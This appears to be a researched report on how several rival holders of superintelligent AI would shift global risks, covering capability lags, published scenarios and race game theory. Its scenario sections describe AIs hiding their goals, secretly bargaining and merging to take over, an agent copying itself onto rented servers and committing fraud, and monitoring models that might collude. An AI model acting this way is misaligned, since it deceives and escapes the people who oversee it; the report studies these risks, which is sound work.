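# Several rival holders of superintelligent AI: which risks would fall and which would rise

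## The question, and who holds advanced AI today

Artificial intelligence (AI) that could read the genetic material in hospital samples might detect an unknown virus early enough for doctors to isolate the few people carrying it. Much of the same biological skill would help someone who wanted to start an epidemic make a virus and spread it. AI could bring both benefits and dangers in other areas too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that very capable AI could help states monitor arms control agreements, but could also speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis.

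AI can therefore lower some large risks while raising others, and rivalry between those who control it affects which effect is larger. Governments on good terms can share an early warning of an outbreak within hours, while rivals may withhold it. A company in a hurry may also release a capable system before anyone has checked what harm it could help users do. The question is how the balance of risks changes when several rival states or companies hold highly capable AI and coordinate poorly.

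### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it may be as far ahead of us as we are of field mice. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), some experts reserve the term for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

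Since September 2026 the US government has used the word to mean AI in general. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported on 22 September that official documents would call AI "super intelligence". President Donald Trump's executive order, quoted by Tom's Hardware in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". In US texts from after that date, including any about talks with Beijing, the term may therefore refer to any present-day AI.

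Experts do not agree that any existing system is superintelligent. A few researchers say AGI already exists. Most of the 2,778 experts who answered a 2023 survey expected it later. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though Rendall and colleagues say that estimates have moved considerably earlier since then. Much of what anyone can say about a world with several superintelligent systems is therefore inference from formal models, the history of earlier rivalries and the behaviour of weaker systems.

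In a multi-actor scenario, several states, companies or groups control highly capable AI and none dominates the rest. In a single-holder scenario, one actor gains a lasting decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion partly by whether it predicts such an advantage. Under what they call the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains this advantage and can neutralise every opponent with little loss to itself. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over a great deal of human work without overturning the military balance. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it. A multi-actor world can last only if the dominance doctrine is false, or if nobody gets far enough ahead for it to come true. It also depends on people keeping control of AI, because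 a system that escaped its makers could become the single holder itself.

Rival holders also face a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose the United States speeds up its AI programme for fear of falling behind. China cannot tell whether the aim is protection or dominance, so it speeds up too, and both end up less secure. AI makes this worse than missiles did in one respect, because nobody can count it in satellite photographs and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which is a major reason they advise the United States not to provoke a race.

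### The present holders

The strongest systems belong to American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models with 65 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which ranks models across many tests. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, places nearly every Western laboratory between the two. The American companies keep the weights of their best models private. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer, who can watch for misuse, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model.

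China's developers include the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a group of younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Most of them publish the weights of their best models. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and that the American advantage in computing power is roughly 16 to 1. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI.

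Publishing a model's weights greatly increases the number of holders, since anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase all run Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Price is a large part of the appeal. The San Francisco start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. But anyone with a downloaded copy can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that the safeguards on Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of comparable American models, and noted that a user who hosts the model can bypass them anyway.

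Chinese models and open models are overlapping but distinct groups. Google DeepMind publishes the weights of its Gemma models, while Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only as a hosted service. A lag measured for one group is therefore only a rough guide to the other group's lag.

### The measured gaps

The usual way to measure a gap is to find the earlier closed model that an open or Chinese model matches, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch's findings on the subject. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking skill alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The lags for GLM-5.2 in the table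 come from the release dates of the models that CAISI judged similar.

| Measured by | Models | Skill | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese | general | since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | open-weight | general | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | open-weight | general | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
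| AISI | open-weight | cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general | July 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | July 2026 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | open-weight | cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from exercises for novices to problems that require a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appeared to be closing.

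The gap may have closed only because the comparison ended just before closed models jumped ahead. In April 2026 two of them, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking skill that AISI had recorded, and the institute warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would do the same. The next strong Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did not match those advances. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with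 no defenders.

Other reports from 2026 describe almost no gap. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index declared the difference between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March. An October article in El Financiero describes Kimi K3 as practically equal at its July launch to Anthropic's most advanced model, although government testers had found it far behind the leaders at hacking. The choice of task probably explains much of this disagreement. El Financiero's article includes a trial in which seven models each built an online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. When nearly every model can finish a task, the cheaper model is the better buy, but the results don't show which model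 is ahead. Hard tasks matter more for the dangers this report considers.

The true gaps may be longer than the months in the table. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public tests may understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, although faulty hosting of the open models can exaggerate the gap. Release dates also understate the American lead, because American laboratories often use their best models internally for months before selling them. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a ChinaTalk article, adds two months to the lead for this reason, based on its author's personal estimate.

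The lag also seems to be growing again. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it lacks the chips. Tom's Hardware says the lag could grow to as much as nine months. That projection is based on a few weeks of news and is much weaker evidence than the test results.

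### Why a few months matter

The most capable AI models are improving quickly. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. Growth in a separate measure, the length of task that a model can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

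The distance between two holders in ability is roughly the lag multiplied by the pace. At 14 points a year, a rival seven months behind is about 8 points behind, which is the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If the pace doubled and the lag stayed at seven months, the rival would be 16 points behind without having slowed down at all. (The conversion is loose. The open models that Epoch AI found four months behind were also 8 points behind, presumably because the top score moves in jumps and a newly matched model may already have a much stronger successor.)

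Short lags between developers make several holders plausible. Whatever one laboratory can do now, a competitor can probably do within a year, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can probably do it soon afterwards. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, is six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skill. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, it turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to prepare, and AISI urges them to do so.

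Followers stay close to the leaders partly because they can build on the leaders' work. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the American advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories recover about half of that through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one. The evidence for the distillation figure is thin, but the remaining lead of six or seven months is close to the lag that others have measured. Followers also buy last year's training data at a discount and copy methods that others have already paid to prove.

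Amadori and colleagues report a counterargument from the dominance camp. Once AI does most AI research, a better system improves itself faster, so the leader's advantage grows at an increasing rate. A lead of a few months at that point could become impossible to close. Rendall and colleagues collect the replies: spies could soon erase such a lead, even superintelligence might struggle against a determined nuclear power's countermeasures, and brilliant designs must still be procured and manufactured.

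Since 2023, Chinese models have stayed 4 to 14 months behind the leading American ones, neither catching up nor falling far behind, even as progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed. During those years, though, the leaders sold their best models to the public, including their competitors. ChinaTalk estimates that if American laboratories held back each new model for another six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new material to learn from. A leader that kept its strongest system for its own research would give rivals less to copy at the time when, if the dominance camp is right, the lead matters most.

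## Futures in which several actors hold highly capable AI

People who study a world with several superintelligent systems mostly write scenarios, which are invented histories that follow a set of assumptions to an ending. A scenario can help a reader find the assumption its ending depends on, but it can't show how likely that ending is.

Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He called a multi-actor world "multipolar" and contrasted it with a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. His account of a multipolar world is mainly economic. Owners can copy digital workers cheaply, so wages fall below what a person needs to live on and nearly all income goes to owners of capital. Bostrom also thought such a world might not last, because a later jump in technology or a global treaty could produce a singleton.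 More recent writers have paid more attention to rival states.

### The main scenarios

*The future of AI* (2025), by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets out five scenarios, each with two endings. CFG started from 25 factors that could shape AI's course and based the scenarios mainly on whether AI rapidly speeds up its own development and whether one dominant actor or several competitors lead the field.

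Of the five, CFG's Arms race comes closest to poorly coordinated rivalry. The United States and China each draw their AI companies into a secret state project. Chinese spies steal American model weights in 2027, and China briefly catches up. By mid-2028 it is falling behind again, and its leaders fear that American AI could soon disable their nuclear weapons. China proposes a pause on military AI, but the United States refuses because neither side could verify that the other was complying.

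The story then splits into two endings. In the Hot war ending, Chinese troops land on Taiwan, automated command systems retaliate within seconds, and the United States and China strike each other's data centres. Washington warns that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike. In the Multipolar world ending, China blockades the island and threatens nuclear action. Washington then agrees to pause some of its military AI if China does the same and makes trade concessions. Both endings have the same two holders, technology and distrust, but only the blockade gives the two governments a little time to bargain (the American ultimatum runs for 72 hours).

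For *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 experts on AI and geopolitics. They chose eight scenarios for the size of their effects, without claiming that any is probable. In four of them, several actors are in a close race to build AGI, and the outcome depends largely on how much it costs to build. If AGI stays expensive, only large firms and states can afford it, and the result may be Cold War 2, a tense standoff between the United States and China. If it becomes cheap, the result is the Wild Frontier, where companies, criminals and political radicals have it too and governments lose power to all of them.

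The other two racing scenarios depend on more specific conditions. In one, a coalition of democracies pulls ahead, but only if allies jointly restrict chip exports, developers can make AGI reliable, and the technology favours neither attack nor defence. In the other, the Corked Bottle, an AI accident frightens governments into a treaty before AGI has spread.

Leading models are expensive to build, but published ones are nearly free to copy. So the United States could be in something like Cold War 2 with China and, at the same time, in a milder Wild Frontier with everyone who downloads the models either country publishes.

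Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes a bad outcome with no single cause in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well. If it turns out badly, he expects a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which none of the parties intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, voters blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows data centre construction. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their richest clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The US government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and national security agencies. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret push of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted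 to strike first.

Several steps in that chain are precautions. Restricting new models makes another terrorist attack harder but also hides each country's progress from the other. Barak describes a general trade-off between control and distribution, in which tighter access lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risk that a few people or governments gain too much power.

| Scenario | Who holds the AI | Do people control it? | How the holders relate | How it ends |
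|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: multipolar outcome | many owners | partly | economic competition | wages collapse; a singleton may form later |
| CFG: Hot war | US and China | only nominally in battle | open war | at the edge of nuclear war |
| CFG: Multipolar world | US and China, later the EU | yes | truce with inspectors | three wary blocs |
| CFG: Unstable pause | US and China | increasingly uncertain | limited agreement | both resume the race |
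| CFG: Loss of control | the AIs themselves | no | secret bargaining between AIs | one merged AI rules |
| Pavel and colleagues: Coalition of democracies | US and allies, with rivals behind | yes | allies restrict chips | the American lead widens |
| Pavel and colleagues: Cold War 2 | US and China | mostly | rivalry, little cooperation on safety | standoff with a risk of war |
| Pavel and colleagues: Wild Frontier | states, firms and private groups | often not | free-for-all | governments lose power |
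| Pavel and colleagues: Corked Bottle | US and China | both doubt it | treaty that both evade | slow, unstable race |
| Barak: hot mess | US and China | yes, with lapses | secrecy and fear | temptation to strike first |

### People as holders, and AIs as parties

In most of these stories, people give the orders and use AI against one another. In CFG's Take-off scenario, people gradually stop giving the orders, as executives and officials come to approve whatever the AI recommends because it is nearly always right.

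In the Loss of control ending, most of the advanced systems have been hiding their goals, many of which conflict. The systems avoid open conflict because they could destroy one another. After months of negotiation, they agree to build a successor that will pursue a weighted mix of their goals, and it takes over the world. The AIs coordinate very well, but people lose out because they have no part in the negotiation.

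The value of coordination depends on who the parties are. Governments can spare their populations a war by keeping a treaty. If the parties are AIs, however, they may have settled their differences at humanity's expense, and people might be safer if the AIs had continued to distrust each other.

Many cases would fall between these two. In Arms race, human commanders no longer plan operations and only approve simulations. Two presidents could still sign a treaty, but it would restrain their forces only to the extent that the presidents, rather than the planning systems, decided what those forces did.

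### What shaky coordination looks like

The rivals in these scenarios make agreements, but the agreements usually leave out the most dangerous work. In CFG's Diplomacy scenario, a commercial AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and collects about $140,000, mainly by fraud, before its developer and the US military shut it down. The incident frightens the US and Chinese governments into a deal to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public and to ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. Both governments keep developing better models internally because they fear falling behind. The deal keeps the most powerful AI away from terrorists but barely affects the race between the two governments.

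Weak verification adds to these problems. In the Multipolar world ending, the two governments know where each other's main data centres are but suspect that there are hidden ones. Inspectors also struggle to tell whether a data centre is serving ordinary customers or secretly improving a military model. Barak likewise warns that developers might disguise training as everyday use. In the Corked Bottle, the United States and China both sign the treaty and evade it, while each watches the other for sudden scientific breakthroughs or unusual economic growth that would reveal a secret programme.

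A party can leave such an agreement without renouncing it. In the Unstable pause ending of Diplomacy, the head of the leading American company tells a new president in 2031 that the country needs the company's latest system to stay ahead of China. The president approves a twelve-month "controlled pilot" for government research, and China starts its own within days. Both governments describe the pilots as ways to build confidence, but generals on each side treat them as a race.

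In the "Multipolar world" ending, CFG is more hopeful about the truce. Each accusation of cheating leads to cyberattacks and threats, but neither government will start a war over intelligence it cannot confirm, and both give the inspectors more authority after each scare. A shaky agreement could grow stronger this way, but only if leaders hold back when the evidence is poor, which they don't always do. For example, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on intelligence that proved wrong.

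### One holder or several

One argument for having several holders is that no single system would have the power to ruin everything. If one company's AI ran every power grid and army, a hidden flaw in it would affect all of them. Independently built systems are less likely to fail in the same way at the same time, and one can monitor another. Barak thinks such monitoring works with today's models, because a model that does its task badly is not secretly cooperating with the model that checks it. He accepts that more capable systems might learn to collude.

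Having several holders may also keep any one of them from becoming a tyrant. Barak worries about a government whose AI staff would never leak, resign or blow the whistle when told to target its opponents. He wants courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI of their own so they can monitor officials.

This protection depends on having several holders inside each country. If two rival governments each had a monopoly on advanced AI at home, their citizens would have no such protection, even though the world would have more than one holder. CFG's "Arms race" scenario moves toward this outcome, because both states pull their best companies into secret projects.

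The first argument against having several holders is that it raises the risk of war, which a world with one unchallenged power would largely avoid. The second is that rivalry creates pressure to neglect safety. In Take-off, governments and companies refuse any delay that might give a rival a six-month lead, so new models get only minimal checks before release.

Some of that pressure comes from the hope of becoming the single holder, so actors who expected to go on having rivals would have less reason to hurry. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants in their crisis exercises who thought AGI would give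 a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive American response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

More holders also means more people who might use AI to do harm, even if every system obeys its owner perfectly. Late in the story Take-off, terrorists use an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed to design a virus, which they release at an international airport. Intelligence agencies use their own superintelligent AI to detect the signs just in time to cancel flights, and only a few people die.

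One forecaster roughly estimates a two-in-three chance that the leading project will try for sole control and a one-in-three chance that it will aim for a world with several powers. He thinks a bid for sole control would have a one-in-four chance of avoiding existential catastrophe (human extinction or permanent loss of power), and an attempt at a multi-actor world would have a three-in-four chance. Together, these estimates imply about a 17% chance of a single-holder world that avoids catastrophe, a 25% chance of a multi-actor world that avoids it, and a 58% chance of catastrophe.

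These are personal judgements, not results from a model. The favourable figure for several powers also assumes a good deal of cooperation. In most of the multi-actor futures he describes, the nuclear powers build one AI together or sign a treaty they can enforce. Rivals who coordinate poorly would presumably survive less often than three times in four. If they survived only one time in four, they would have no advantage over a bid for sole control.

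### The polarity argument

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein give the most explicit argument that several superintelligences would be safer than one. Each AGI in their argument is an actor in its own right that plans ahead, seeks power and improves itself. They use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether one or several AGIs would end up shaping the future.

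Suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If a single AGI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good future. If many AGIs survive, about 10% of them will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. This aligned minority might gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states often do. People are therefore more likely to survive with many AGIs than with one, unless the AGIs fight for so long that the fighting kills humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this conclusion tentative and accept that frequent conflict could reverse it.

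The argument that at least one system will be aligned is stronger when there are many systems. If each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one of *n* systems is aligned is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 19% for two systems, 41% for five and 99.5% for fifty. The lower figures are more realistic, since only a few companies can build the strongest models today.

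Independence is also doubtful, because developers use similar methods and Chinese laboratories train models on the outputs of American models. A mistake in one system may well appear in the others. If five systems all inherited the same values, they would offer the same 10% chance as one.

An aligned minority must also have enough power to bargain with, and CFG's Loss of control ending illustrates how little such a minority might obtain. A handful of the AIs that merge into the successor still care about people, so the successor spares safe zones with a combined area the size of North America. This saves humanity from extinction, but people don't regain any say over their future. They live comfortably in the zones and are never allowed to leave, and by 2196 only 220 million remain.

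Having several holders can also raise the risk, by the same arithmetic. Suppose each system is 90% likely to be aligned and a single misaligned one could kill everybody. The risk is then 10% with one holder and 41% with five independent holders. The same calculation applies to malicious owners. So the case for several holders depends heavily on whether the well-behaved majority can stop a misaligned system or a malicious owner.

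Barak argues that if intelligence grows with computing power and responsible actors hold most of that power, they can usually out-think an attacker. He is less sure that this holds for biological weapons.

### Whether several holders would last

If the first AGI can eliminate the second before it is able to resist, the benefits of having several never arrive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time. Attack time is how long the first AGI needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival. Lag time is how far behind the second AGI starts. Defence time is how long the second then needs to protect itself. Both also go through the same start-up period, which cancels out. The first AGI ends up alone if

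attack time < lag time + defence time.

With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, all in the same unit, a single survivor is almost certain. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the probability falls to about 0.3%. The lag delays the defender, so a defence that takes as long to prepare as the attack still comes too late.

If the average seven-month lag of Chinese models carried over to AGI, any attack that took less than seven months would succeed, however quickly the follower could build its defences. The model assumes that the leader wants to attack and that the follower has no protection until it has its own AGI. Neither assumption fits today's great powers well, because a government would have to decide to attack and its main rivals already have nuclear weapons. The model is therefore a better guide to AIs that have escaped human control than to states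 that use AI.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards expecting short attack times, which makes the outcome they prefer the less likely one. They draw on cybersecurity research. If an attacker and a defender each have only enough resources to find one flaw in a program, they will probably find different flaws, and the attacker gets in. If both can search thoroughly, the defender finds and repairs nearly every flaw and gains the advantage.

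Barak expects AI to bring software to that second condition, because it makes repairs cheap and gives even small organisations the equivalent of a round-the-clock security staff. He acknowledges that attackers may adopt it sooner than defenders. If they do, a multi-actor world would be most fragile in its first months, while the leader was still well ahead and most flaws were unfixed.

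## Why rivals race, and when they would stop

Careful development takes time, and a developer who fears losing the race may decide not to take it. Several of the scenarios above depend on that decision. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can give rough estimates of how much safety rivals would give up and how bad the danger would have to look before they stopped.

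### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work on the subject builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If a team wins with a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster, however careful the losers were.

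A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − lead. Winning that way is worth about *s* − lead to the follower, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − enmity). So the follower will overtake if

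*s* − lead > *s* × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to *s* > lead ÷ enmity.

The leader can't be any safer than that without losing the race, and it gains nothing by being less safe. Therefore

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

whenever the lead is smaller than the enmity. A leader with a larger lead can afford complete safety.

Capability and safety share one scale, so a lead of 0.2 means the follower could catch up by giving up a fifth of full safety. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. In this second case, the follower could win only with a safety level just under 0.2, so winning would be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower has no reason to overtake, as Armstrong and colleagues' rule for this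 case requires.

Halving the enmity therefore makes the winner safer by the same amount as doubling the lead. Unlike a longer lead, lower enmity is something both rivals can have at once.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. The average gap between the best team and the next best is then the maximum divided by one more than the number of teams, which is a third of the maximum with two teams and a sixth with five. Adding teams therefore shrinks the average lead, and the winner is less careful when its lead is smaller.

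The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table shows that chance, calculated from the paper's formulas with a maximum capability of 2, a value that makes skill fairly important compared with cutting corners.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
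| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this example, two bitter rivals take no risks when neither knows how capable either team is, but they face a 42% chance of disaster when both know both teams' capabilities. Without that information, a team gains little from a small cut in safety, because the cut changes the result only if the race happens to be close. The cut also makes the team's victory more dangerous even when it would have won anyway. Teams that know they are close can see that a small cut will decide the race. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but strong teams, which usually win, mostly don't.

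Both effects have exceptions. If enmity and maximum capability are each 0.5, two teams face a 67% chance of disaster with full information, compared with 78% when each knows only about itself. Adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only about themselves and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then almost certain to be a strong team that did not need to take risks.

Today's developers sit somewhere between the columns. Public rankings tell them roughly how many months apart they are, but nobody knows how far away superintelligence is. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this ignorance left AI researchers effectively unaware of their own capabilities. They also pointed out that using secrecy as a remedy makes trust harder to build. A government would be unlikely to agree to stop unless it could check that its rival had stopped too.

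### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Teams in this model can choose how careful to be, but they cannot call off the race. Whether states would call off a race depends on what each would do if it were sure the other had stopped.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use it to describe how advocates of racing see the situation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other won't. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs from the two papers. Only their order within a column matters much.

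| Result for one state | Prisoner's dilemma (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

The games differ in the second row. A state that expects to gain more by racing alone than by mutual restraint will break any agreement it can. If a lone racer would probably lose control of its own system or start a war, it has no such incentive. Showing that a mutual race is dangerous isn't enough to change the game. After setting out the risks, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

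In a trust dilemma, each side may need only a little trust in the other to hold back. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, if *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better once *p* exceeds one in nine. That threshold depends on their very high payoff for mutual restraint, which nobody has measured.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a state could knowingly gamble with human survival. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back. It considers China going ahead equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. A government concerned only with its own survival would choose the 10% risk. If an agreement cut the 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back.

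### When both sides would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines both games in a single model, in which two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's effective capability, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. That chance is zero if the winner paused.

Four quantities determine what each state prefers:

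- The lead is the difference in capability between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) is how easily the weaker side could win anyway.
- The winner's advantage (*W*) runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where it gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (*C*) is how bad a catastrophe would be, measured against a safe win.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. A government that saw no difference between total defeat and human extinction would have a *W* of 1 and a *C* of 0.

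If two equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.5 to each. If one breaks away, its chance of winning rises to about 82%. With a 15% chance that such a win ends in catastrophe, breaking away is worth 0.695 − 0.123*C*, where *C* is the harm from a catastrophe. This is less than 0.5 when *C* exceeds 1.59, so neither state then wants to be the first to race.

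If the other state is already racing, pausing is much harder to justify. Joining the race is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*, and pausing is worth 0.182 − 0.123*C*, so pausing is better only when *C* exceeds 8.86. Pausing alone cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the reckless rival then usually wins.

The formulas in the appendix to the paper generalise these two comparisons. Write *r* for the risk of racing (0.15) and *q* for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The state will pause if its rival pauses when

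*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ *r*) × (1 − exp(−*r*/σ)) × *q* − 1

and will pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*) × *W* ÷ *r*) × (exp(*r*/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1.

For the frontrunner, *q* is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(lead/σ)), and for the laggard it is one minus that. The two states' thresholds combine to give four possible "worlds", shown here for equal states and for a lead of 0.2.

| World | What the states do | Cost *C*, no lead | Cost *C*, lead of 0.2 |
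|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | both race | below 1.59 | below 1.35 |
| Trust | both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.59 to 8.86 | does not occur |
| Subversion | frontrunner pauses, laggard races | does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | both pause | above 8.86 | above 3.56 |

With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both rivals pause, so it has little to gain by taking risks. The laggard's chance is 12% if both pause but 38% if it races while the frontrunner pauses, so a careful frontrunner can end up pausing alone. When *C* is above 3.56, the laggard no longer wants to exploit the frontrunner's caution, and the pause holds even if the rivals don't trust each other.

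Restraint also becomes easier when winning matters less or is less certain. For equal states, reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the thresholds from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16, because a state gains less by cutting corners if luck will largely decide the race.

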